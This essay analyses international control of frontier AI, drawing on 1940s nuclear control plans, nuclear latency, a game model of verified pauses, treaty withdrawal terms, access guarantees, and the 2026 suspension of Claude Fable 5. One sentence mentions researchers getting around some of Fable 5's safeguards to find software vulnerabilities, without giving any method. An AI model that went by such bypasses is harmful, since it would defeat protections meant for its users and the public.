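In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to control atomic energy, and the United States needed a policy to bring to it. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the committee responsible for the policy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's technical consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They produced the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

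The consultants first asked whether inspection alone could work. Suppose a treaty let every country run reactors but forbade anyone to put the plutonium in a bomb. Countries would still be rivals, each would suspect the others of cheating, and the ban itself would tempt them to evade it. The consultants concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security under such a treaty. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed 22 years later, is quite close to what they rejected.)

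The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that made bomb material. Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical research and small reactors, under license. Inspectors would then no longer have to judge what a mine or reactor was for. If a country opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a violation and a warning to everyone else.

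The Authority would also do research, including on weapons, because inspectors who only policed the field would soon know too little to recognize new dangers. The consultants expected creative work to attract better people than policing would.

The international authority's plants would still stand on national soil, where the host country could seize them. The consultants did not think guards could prevent this. They wanted the charter to distribute plants and stockpiles to maintain a "strategic balance" among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes this balance as the plan's main protection, because a seizure would reveal warlike intent while other countries were still able to respond.

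The response would take time, so the consultants also wanted the Authority to keep its stocks small and, where possible, in forms unsuitable for bombs. Wu (1972), in the Congressional Research Service study *The Baruch Plan*, reports that they estimated a country would need about a year after a seizure to build a threatening number of bombs. One consultant imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to seize a plant. The other members would notice that their inspectors had disappeared and go to war with conventional weapons, starting by bombing the plant.

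The plan therefore made every host country a latent nuclear state and relied on that for its safety. Forethought's draft treaty would similarly place half of the consortium's data centers outside the United States. But spreading data centers would protect the members less than spreading reactors would have. A country that seized a data center with the consortium's best model inside could run the model the same day, whereas bombs required another year of work. The other hosts would need copies of the model too, or a way to disable the stolen one.

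Lilienthal's group would probably have objected to dormant national AI programs as well. The designs for an AGI consortium leave advanced chips in national hands and forbid only certain uses, so inspectors would again have to judge what the chips were being used for. Lilienthal's group could avoid this problem because uranium had few commercial uses in 1946. Governments today could hardly hand all their AI chips to an international body without shutting down much of their computing industry.

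### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history of the period, the Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, and so depended on American and Soviet cooperation. Baruch thought this gave only a warning, perhaps as short as three months. Lilienthal agreed that the plan was a warning device but said absolute security was impossible.

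Baruch added penalties for violations, with war as the last resort, and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. He presented the plan on June 14, 1946. Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones within three months, then work out a system of supervision.

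Most governments preferred the American plan. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based on it that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical schemes like this can win broad support. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. The talks ended that November.

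The veto was the most visible dispute. When the United Nations was founded, the United States had itself insisted on a veto because it would not let others order its troops into war. Baruch's exception to the veto looked to the Soviet Union like an attack on the postwar settlement, and gave it a reason to refuse that had little to do with atomic energy. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested letting the control body decide some matters by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain by not exploring this.

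The two countries disagreed more deeply about the transition. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its bomb program while the United States kept its bombs until the controls worked. The United States never specified which conditions would satisfy it, so no one knew how long that would take. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had also reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed partway, the existing plants would still be in the United States. The State Department had published the report, so Soviet officials could read this too. A few weeks after the talks began, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini.

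The Soviet government also feared that foreigners running mines and plants on its territory would learn where it was weak. American officials were too confident about how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 25 years, but it took only about three from the opening of the talks. Wu argues that this mistake encouraged the Americans to insist on their own terms.

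Wu admits that nobody knew for certain how Soviet leaders had reasoned, and doubts that a cleverer proposal would have worked. Any workable system would have needed a profound change in how both countries thought about sovereignty and security. That makes the veto look less important than it did at the time.

Most supporters of the Baruch Plan trusted the United States, could not build a bomb soon, or both. The Soviet Union distrusted the United States and was already building a bomb, so waiting improved its position. If the same pattern held for AI, the countries best able to restart would be the hardest to recruit. China is only months behind the United States, so it would probably reject an American offer to share control after some unspecified transition, as the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's.

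### A disarmed world of states that could rearm

No government carried out the 1946 plan, so nobody learned whether countries that could all build bombs would leave one another alone. Strategists have since argued about a similar world, in which every nuclear power has disarmed but still knows how to rearm.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who won the Nobel Prize for work on conflict and cooperation, expected it to be dangerous. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, reasoned roughly as follows:

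1. Having the bomb is a matter of degree. What counts is how many weapons a government could produce and how soon, much as Switzerland hardly has an army but could have one tomorrow.
2. Disarmament cannot remove this ability. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer of a home refrigerator, and a responsible government would assume that others had hidden some.
3. If a major war seemed likely, each government would expect the others to rearm and would have to start rearming too.
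4. The first to finish a few weapons could destroy the others' facilities, or threaten to do so unless they surrendered.
5. Governments would foresee all this, so even in peacetime they would keep hair-trigger plans for rearming and lists of targets to attack.

Schelling wrote that in a disarmed world "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." Existing arsenals seemed safer because the nuclear powers had spent two decades learning to hide and disperse their weapons so that no surprise attack could destroy them all. A disarmed state's laboratories would have no such protection. Schelling also pointed out that no nuclear weapons existed in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before World War II ended.

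In "The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament" (1998), the political scientist Charles Glaser made the related argument that disarmament makes a small head start more valuable. Ten extra warheads hardly matter between countries that have thousands, but they could be decisive against a country that has none. Glaser added that if great powers got on well enough for disarmament to be safe, their existing arsenals wouldn't be very dangerous either.

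The journalist Jonathan Schell had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Abolition* (1984), which proposed "weaponless deterrence". Governments would abolish their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them within an agreed time. If one cheated, it would at first have only a small arsenal. The treaty would let the others keep defenses against that arsenal, which would protect them while they rebuilt their own weapons and retaliated. A government that expected this would see little point in cheating.

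In the 1990s the analyst Michael Mazarr developed a less drastic version called virtual nuclear arsenals. Countries would take their warheads apart and store the pieces separately under inspection. No country could launch a sudden attack, but each could reassemble its weapons if another did so first. *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (Ford 2010) calls both ideas "countervailing reconstitution" and studies them as a way to make today's arsenals easier to reduce.

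Schelling disliked proposals to store warheads apart from their missiles. An enemy could then disable a weapon by destroying the warhead, the missile or the road between them. If inspectors visited the storage sites, the locations would not be secret. Plans to concentrate AI chips in a few monitored data centers have the same weakness.

George Perkovich and James Acton gave more attention to the rules that would govern a disarmed state's reserves. In their 2008 study, published with replies from critics in the Carnegie Endowment's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, they asked whether punishment for breaking out should be automatic and whether countries should be allowed to withdraw at all. They also considered an internationally controlled nuclear force as one alternative to national reserves. In one of the replies, which Ford quotes, Brad Roberts objected that we know much more about the restraint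 abolition requires than about the deterrence it requires. The chapter on abolition in Perkovich's later work for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) is titled "disarmed competition", which implies that the rivalry would continue.

Much of the dispute turns on timing. Let d be the time others need to notice that a country is rearming, r the time they need to answer, and b the time the country needs to gain a decisive advantage. Rearming secretly does not pay if

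d + r < b.

Schell and Mazarr hoped to meet this condition through inspections, defenses and a well-prepared reserve. But a reserve that helps an honest country respond quickly also helps a dishonest one break out quickly, so making everyone readier shortens both r and b and doesn't reliably help. Inspections and defenses are better because they shorten d or lengthen b without speeding up anyone's rearmament. In a crisis, however, several countries might start rearming at once because each expected the others to, and catching the cheater would then no longer help.

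Schelling did think countries in a crisis might, "just might", avoid a race by agreeing to rearm together up to small arsenals, under the inspections they already had. An AI treaty could include such an agreement from the start. If one member restarted, the others could resume training at an agreed pace, with inspectors still in the data centers, instead of racing.

An AGI consortium that kept developing models would also differ from a disarmed world because it would already have the strongest ones. A member that restarted its own program would face something like Perkovich and Acton's international force rather than equally unprepared rivals. Schelling's warning applies more directly to a consortium that had halted or broken up.

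### The price of a stable pause

Schelling complained that nobody was working through such scenarios in detail. Gan, whose catch-up formula calculates how long a rival needs to overtake a halted leader, does some of this work for AI with a game in which two countries have agreed to pause. Each country decides whether to comply or restart secretly.

The example gives both countries the same payoffs. Each values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both restart. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one restarts, and 40 percent if both do. Restarting lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

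| What a country does | What its rival does | The country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Restarts without an answer | Pauses | 3.2 |
| Restarts | Restarts | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Restarts without an answer | 0.6 |

If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each does better by restarting, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other restarts. Both therefore restart, and each gets 1.0.

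Monitoring can change this. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average, and the other country has a response window of w months to act on them, the chance of catching a cheater in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

A cheater gets 1.0 if caught, because the other country restarts too, and 3.2 otherwise. The cheater's expected reward falls to 2.5, the reward for complying, when the chance of being caught is about 32 percent. Over a 12-month window, inspectors can reach that chance if they make one discovery every 31 months on average.

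That is a low standard, and a cheater would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The threat works only because a cheater loses a good deal if caught. Governments would need six times as much monitoring to hold a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent. In the example, that monitoring would cost more than three times what they gain from the agreement.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), so it will spend no more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 buys 0.056 discoveries a month, which is enough to deter cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks as both countries keep adding chips, and it falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement was worth.

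| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the game's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The rival is six months behind but has equal compute and learns nothing from the leader | Never |
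| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

With cheaper monitoring, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8, because the pause ends at month 36 and a secret restart that late could no longer overtake the leader before both sides were free to resume. If the price of monitoring doubled, the countries would need a 13.8-month window, but they have only 12 months at the beginning.

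The two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months, which is a good reason to let the leader keep its program ready to restart. Letting the rival do the same would be harmful because the leader would have less time to act.

Near-equals are harder to deter because they catch up sooner. Deterring the equal-compute rival in the table, which needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries had equally good models, a secret restart would put the cheater ahead immediately, and no amount of monitoring could deter it if a slight lead were decisive. Cooperation becomes possible only if the cheater would need a longer lead, and in the example even a required lead of six months is too short.

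Unequal stakes can damage the agreement just as much. If the leader could expect 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement could last only until month 2.9.

Gan stresses that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. The dates also depend on whether the threat to restart is believable. In the example, restarting after the other side has cheated has a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for continuing to wait, so the threat is believable. But the AI scenario behind the catch-up times is far more dangerous, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather let its rival win than join the race, so its threat would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable,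 and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

Countries may also race even when monitoring is good enough to make cooperation possible. Suppose inspectors have a 40 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, somewhat more than the minimum cooperation requires. By the payoffs in the table, a country should then comply only if it is at least 57 percent sure that its rival is complying. At the minimum level of monitoring, it would have to be certain. This calculation extends Gan's game, but it shows how Schelling's crisis could begin even if neither country wants a race, because each comes to doubt that the other is complying.

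### From two rivals to a consortium

Gan's game covers two countries that have both stopped. A consortium would have more members and might keep improving its models, which would make it harder to overtake. It could also expel a cheater and cut off its access, so a cheater would gain less than in the game. Sharing the cost of inspections would also help.

More members means more chances for one to restart. Suppose each of the nine founders in Forethought's draft had a 2 percent chance of restarting in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one restarted would be 17 percent a year and 60 percent over five years. The 2 percent figure is invented, and real decisions would not be independent, because one restart could easily set off others, especially among members that had joined only because everyone else was holding back.

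Mistakes would also matter more. Inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm, and everyone sees what they find. In a consortium, an ally's spies might report a suspicious data center but refuse to share the evidence. The members would then have to decide whether to restart based on a claim they could not check. This would probably happen more often with nine reserves to watch than with two.

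A member might also leave the response to someone else. If South Korea restarted, the Netherlands could hope that the United States and Japan would deal with it, and save itself the expense. An agreement that simply allows every member to restart may leave each waiting for the others. The threat to answer a restart is therefore more convincing if the treaty specifies who must act.

### How an end date turns a reserve into preparation

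A treaty with a fixed end date can also give its members a reason to prepare for its expiry. AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse would use its last months to get ready for a larger effort. The treaty might then have to restrict preparation as well, which would be harder to enforce. A fixed term does have advantages, as Finke notes. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, and many past treaties have had fixed terms.

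Finke makes this point about developers, but governments would have the same incentive. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battleships, had a minimum term of about 14 years and allowed members to leave with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934. Before the treaty expired at the end of 1936, its engineers were already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit. A shipyard began building it in 1937.

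A dormant AI program could follow a similar timetable. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, and a large data center takes perhaps 12 to 18 months to build. A government that wanted to start training on the day the limits ended would have to break ground during the fourth year and order its chips by then. Engineers who had been working on robots or medical software would begin returning to the national program. None of this would violate a treaty that restricted only training runs.

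Other members would see the construction and respond. Since nobody could legally begin training before the end date, they would compete mainly to have the largest program ready by then. Even if every member complied until the agreement ended, the race that followed could be faster than the one it had stopped.

An end date makes outright cheating less attractive late in the pause. In Gan's example, a rival that secretly restarted in the last few months would not overtake the leader before everyone was free to resume. It would still gain some ground, but it might do nearly as well by legally building a larger data center.

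A possible extension wouldn't remove the incentive to prepare. Under Finke's proposal, a new organization would use the five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A cautious government would have to prepare before it knew the outcome. If x is the chance that the agreement lapses, L the loss from being unprepared and c the cost of preparing, preparation pays when

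xL > c.

If being unprepared would be ten times as bad for a government as preparing, it should prepare even when it thinks the agreement has an 80 percent chance of surviving. The interim term in Forethought's draft would be harder to plan for, because its end depends partly on when AGI arrives. Members would probably start preparing whenever they thought AGI was close, which is when the consortium would most need them to be calm.

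Tying a restart to conditions instead of a date would reduce this problem. Finke would require the conditions to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and dangerous upheavals in society. Members could not know in advance when scientists would solve these problems. But companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of the conditions whether or not the danger had passed, and governments would watch for signs that the companies were succeeding.

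### How the notice period sets the level of readiness

The right to withdraw means the agreement could end at any time. Finke suggests four months' notice, which is fairly short by past standards. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, about 28 percent had shorter notice periods. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months.

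Finke chose four months with an outside country in mind, but the notice period would also determine how ready each member's reserve had to be. If any member could leave and begin training in four months, the others would need to be able to restart in about four months too. Few could build a large data center that quickly, so they would want one already built, with a team that had practiced using it. With a year's notice, a member could keep plans, a site and a smaller team, and start building only after another member announced it was leaving.

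A longer notice period would therefore let members keep their programs more dormant, provided they trusted one another to observe it. But it would make joining less attractive to a government worried about a rival that hasn't joined. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI had signed.

The wording of the withdrawal clause also matters. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. A consortium could prevent this by requiring the full notice period each time a member announces its withdrawal.

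## Access guarantees and security assurances as substitutes for a national reserve

A strict withdrawal clause matters less if members have little reason to leave. For decades, the United States and the IAEA have offered countries military protection, civil nuclear technology and a reserve supply of fuel to persuade them to do without a bomb or an enrichment plant of their own. Proposed AGI consortiums would offer members a share of the profits, access to the models, and joint control over the computers that run them.

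### South Korea's French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee objected strongly and soon afterward started a secret nuclear weapons program, the 890 Project. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) cites research that treats the withdrawal as a major cause of the program. The fall of South Vietnam in 1975 deepened South Korean doubts about American protection.

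South Korea's weapons program needed plutonium, and the country was arranging to buy a small reprocessing plant from France, supposedly for research. In October 1975 Robert Ingersoll, the US deputy secretary of state, told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted this point was "devastating".

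Washington threatened to withhold things South Korea wanted. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* describes a plan to warn Seoul that it could lose American nuclear aid, particularly a loan for its second American-built power reactor. Some officials thought the Koreans were partly bluffing. A memo published by the National Security Archive recommends keeping up the pressure but notes that the United States would have less leverage if South Korea could buy from another supplier.

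American diplomats therefore worked on the other sellers as well. Canada refused to sell South Korea a reactor unless it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Park ratified it in April 1975. According to Burr, a French official told the Americans that there "wasn't much money" in reprocessing plants and that France would accept a cancellation if its company recovered its costs. South Korea gave up the French purchase in early 1976.

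Historians disagree about what changed Park's mind. Some credit American threats to withdraw military and economic support. Others, including Lyong Choi, think Park used the program as a bargaining chip and dropped it when the United States promised to keep protecting South Korea. Han (2023), in *The Failed Plan*, objects that the promise and the cancellation merely happened at about the same time, and instead credits an offer of civil nuclear technology that would not help South Korea build a bomb. Park's papers may be lost, so the dispute could be hard to settle.

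The settlement stopped the plant, but South Korea remained interested in a bomb. In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops, which revived South Korea's fear of abandonment until he shelved the plan two years later. Most South Koreans still want a bomb, and Burr notes that South Korean sources suggested in 2017 that the country could make a testable device in six to nine months.

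### Taiwan

Taiwan began weapons research after China's first nuclear test in 1964. By 1973 it had a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium, and its scientists were working on a small laboratory to separate the plutonium. Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would give up reprocessing, and the next year the United States made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because its nuclear power stations would depend on American fuel and equipment.

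Taiwan received much less protection in return than South Korea did. In 1979 the United States recognized the government in Beijing and gave notice that it was ending its defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress promised to sell Taiwan arms but did not promise to defend it.

Taiwanese scientists later resumed work on plutonium. The United States learned the details from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, who fled to the United States in January 1988. It then had Taiwan shut down the reactor. The United States had now stopped the program twice, mostly through pressure, but the second time it needed a spy to discover the work.

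### What Article IV promised

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. This gave governments an incentive to join. South Korea got its Canadian reactor and now has one of the world's largest nuclear industries.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no quantity, price or supplier. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked, and some existing customers learned that their contracts were now conditional. Brazil was one of those customers, though the decision had little to do with Brazil. The next year it signed an agreement with West Germany that included enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had not joined the treaty, but customers that had joined depended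 on the same American plants.

Governments could also cite the article to justify acquiring the plants that worried other countries. In 1975 South Korea's acting foreign minister told the American ambassador that Japan was already doing the "same thing" that South Korea planned. The United States could offer Seoul reactors and fuel in place of reprocessing, but it could not easily explain why Japan should have reprocessing as well.

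### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank addresses the gap in supply. It opened in 2019 at a metals plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. Donors paid about $150 million for it. A third came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett.

A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances cut off its supply and it can't get fuel on the market. It must have full IAEA safeguards in force, have no unresolved questions about diverting material, and pay the market price. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions, so a hostile government cannot veto it.

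Countries that buy from the fuel bank don't have to renounce enrichment. Developing countries had suspected that fuel guarantees were meant to take away their Article IV rights, and they would probably have rejected a bank with that condition. The bank therefore offers the most to countries that didn't want an enrichment plant anyway. It supplies uranium as a gas compound, which a manufacturer must turn into fuel assemblies designed for the buyer's reactor. If that manufacturer has joined an embargo against the buyer, the uranium is of little use.

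No country drew on the bank in its first five years. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, but the commercial market was also working well, and there is no good way to separate the two explanations.

### Exclusion from the benefits

A government that gave up its own frontier program would have three main fears. Others might deny it the benefits (exclusion), threaten to withdraw them to extract concessions (coercion), or take over the project's data centers on their territory (seizure).

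Forethought's proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would benefit even countries outside it, provided they respect its limit on training. They would get cheap but restricted use of the models over the internet and could trade in AI products. They would also receive part of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

The profits would be modest for most countries. Of the 10 percent of equity set aside for countries in good standing, half is divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries took part, Spain would hold roughly

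5% ÷ 190 + 5% × 0.6% ≈ 0.056%.

If the project made $1 trillion in a year, Spain would receive about $560 million, or $11 per person. It would have a seat on the board only if it also provided more than 1 percent of the investment.

Owning a share in a supplier does not guarantee delivery of its product either. In the 1970s the shah's government lent $1 billion to help build a French-led enrichment plant, Eurodif, and acquired an indirect 10 percent stake in the company. Iran canceled its orders after the 1979 revolution. It later changed its mind, but France refused to supply the uranium. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

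### Coercion by a majority

A promise of access protects a country from coercion only if the strongest member can't easily revoke it. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States could not decide alone that a member had lost good standing. Like other major decisions, this would require a two-thirds majority. At least five of the other eight founders would have to agree with the United States, and countries that were not founders could supply any remaining votes it needed.

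Smaller forms of pressure would be easier to apply. Prices and usage limits are not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the American majority could presumably set them. A country that annoyed Washington might keep its good standing but wait longer and pay more for the same models.

### Seizure by the host

Forethought intends its shutdown switches and split weights to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centers after the project creates AGI.

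An off switch that relies on a signal fails if the host cuts the cable first. Chips that needed a new permit every few days would be safer, because they would stop when permits no longer arrived. But then any government that could withhold a permit could hold up the whole project.

The number of governments that must agree to a shutdown therefore matters a good deal. Suppose each of the nine founders had a 1 percent chance each year of trying to use its switch for a bad reason, independently of the rest. If one founder could act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 9 percent a year. If two had to agree, it would be about 0.3 percent. These percentages are invented, and allies often act together, but requiring a second government to agree would remove much of the risk while still letting the others stop a seizure.

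The split weights would work like a safe with nine keyholders. The project would encrypt the weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. A standard way to do this, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key S in a polynomial:

f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, and the other coefficients are random. Each founder receives the value of f at one point. Six points determine the whole polynomial and therefore S, while five leave every possible key equally likely.

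The United States could not unlock the model weights alone, but any six of the other founders could unlock them without it. Any four founders could keep them locked by refusing. This protects stored copies better than running ones, since chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. A host that seized a data center while the model was running might find the weights already decrypted, unless the hardware could keep them hidden. Forethought includes the arrangement only "if technically feasible".

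### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

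Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. There may have been other motives for the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and that the order continued an older quarrel over military uses of Claude.

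Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 from June 26. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Foreign governments whose hospitals and companies had lost access were not parties to this agreement.

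### How other governments reacted

Being a US ally did not protect countries from losing access. *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". The European Union negotiated with the White House because Anthropic had no power to restore the service.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming anyone but said it would be a mistake to accept the situation and not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). French politicians called for more support for Mistral, and in *Dependence Day?* (2026) the French AI and Digital Council urged France and Europe to build up their own frontier research. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the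 EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

Much of this was already under way. The European Commission had presented its technological sovereignty package on June 3, and Canada had launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy, including a national supercomputer, on June 4. Demand for national capacity therefore predated the suspension, which gave supporters an example that voters could understand.

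Governments also tried to get a better guarantee. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to keep allies connected. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, and its negotiator mainly asked for assured access to American chips and models. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the negotiator did not get even an informal promise, and that American controls on frontier models had only tightened by October.

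Reiners considers the European fears overblown because the order was a hasty response to a security report, not an attempt to coerce allies. That is probably right about the motive, but a hospital loses its model either way. Nixon's troop withdrawal in 1970 pushed South Korea toward a bomb, though he didn't intend it to. A government that depends on someone else's protection or technology has to consider decisions the supplier makes for its own reasons.

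### The same order against a consortium

Forethought expects its project to hire companies such as Anthropic to develop the models and to put half of its computing power in the United States. An American order could therefore apply to much of the project unless both the treaty and American law exempted it. The table applies the June order to Forethought's design without such an exemption.

| Provision | Effect on the other founders |
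|---|---|
| Profit share | They would still own it, but it would not restore the service |
| Promise of model access | American contractors would have to obey the order first |
| Shutdown switches | They could deny the model to the Americans too, but not turn it back on for themselves |
| Split weights | Any six could unlock a stored copy and run it in data centers outside the United States |

The switches might still discourage such an order, since Washington would know that its own users could lose the model too. But those users lost it anyway in June, and the government kept the order in force for 18 days.

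Split weights would help most, though Forethought proposes them for a different purpose. They would work only if the founders outside the United States had enough chips, kept complete encrypted copies, and had a legal right to decrypt them without American consent. Countries merely in good standing would hold no part of the key, so they would depend on the founders to share the service.

### Whether a guarantee needs a reserve behind it

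Carney's remark that it is "never a good idea to have one option" sums up the case for a national or allied reserve. Any promise of access depends on the government in power, which can change. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, notes that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. A future president could drop a promise to allies just as quickly. Ward-Jackson and McBride's "AI latency" would at least give Europe a fallback if that happened.

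Chavez concludes instead that only Washington can really limit the danger, because Europe could spend years and billions of euros on its own services and still depend on American chips, software and updates. He would allow Washington to cut off an ally only for specific reasons, such as the theft of model weights or a serious security breach. In most cases it would have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential services such as health care would keep running even in an emergency. Congress would eventually put these rules into law. If they had applied in June, the government would have had to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with the flaw in Fable 5.

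One of his precedents is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building new satellites that couldn't degrade it. Removing the ability is a stronger guarantee than promising not to use it. Europe nonetheless finished its own system, Galileo, which began service in 2016.

The objection to reserves inside a consortium is that they undermine its purpose. Forethought wants a monopoly mainly so that developers can slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. Forethought doesn't discuss this, but each member able to restart a national program quickly would make such a pause harder to maintain. Reserves might also help members win concessions through threats. If Choi is right about South Korea, Park got a firmer American commitment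 by starting a bomb program, and other allies could follow his example. If Han is right, Park got civil technology for giving the program up, which would be a similarly worrying precedent. Taiwan is evidence against this concern, since its program brought it no new defense treaty. Volpe's work on bargaining suggests that such threats work best at a moderate level of readiness, which a dormant program could easily reach.

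A little arithmetic shows why the two sides have trouble agreeing. Let V be the value to a member of the consortium's models, and A the value of what it could run by itself. Losing access would cost the member

V − A.

If V is 100, a member with no reserve loses 100 when its access is cut off. A reserve worth 70 reduces that loss to 30, so nobody can extract much by threatening a cutoff. But the member also gives up only 30 if it chooses to leave, so the reserve makes it freer to do so.

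One possible solution, again an inference, is to copy the fuel bank. The consortium could keep recent models and enough chips to run them in a country with no frontier company. An official like the IAEA's director general would open the service to any member that had lost access, unless it had left the consortium or broken the rules. A would then be high after a wrongful cutoff and low after a withdrawal, which a reserve under national control can't achieve. Members would use the models remotely and never hold the weights, so the bank would give them little help in starting a program.

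Such a bank would be harder to run than the one in Kazakhstan. A model can be out of date within months, whereas uranium keeps for decades, so the consortium would have to keep supplying new models, perhaps over American objections. The host country could seize the bank's data center. The chips would probably be American, so the problem Chavez had with spare parts and updates would remain.
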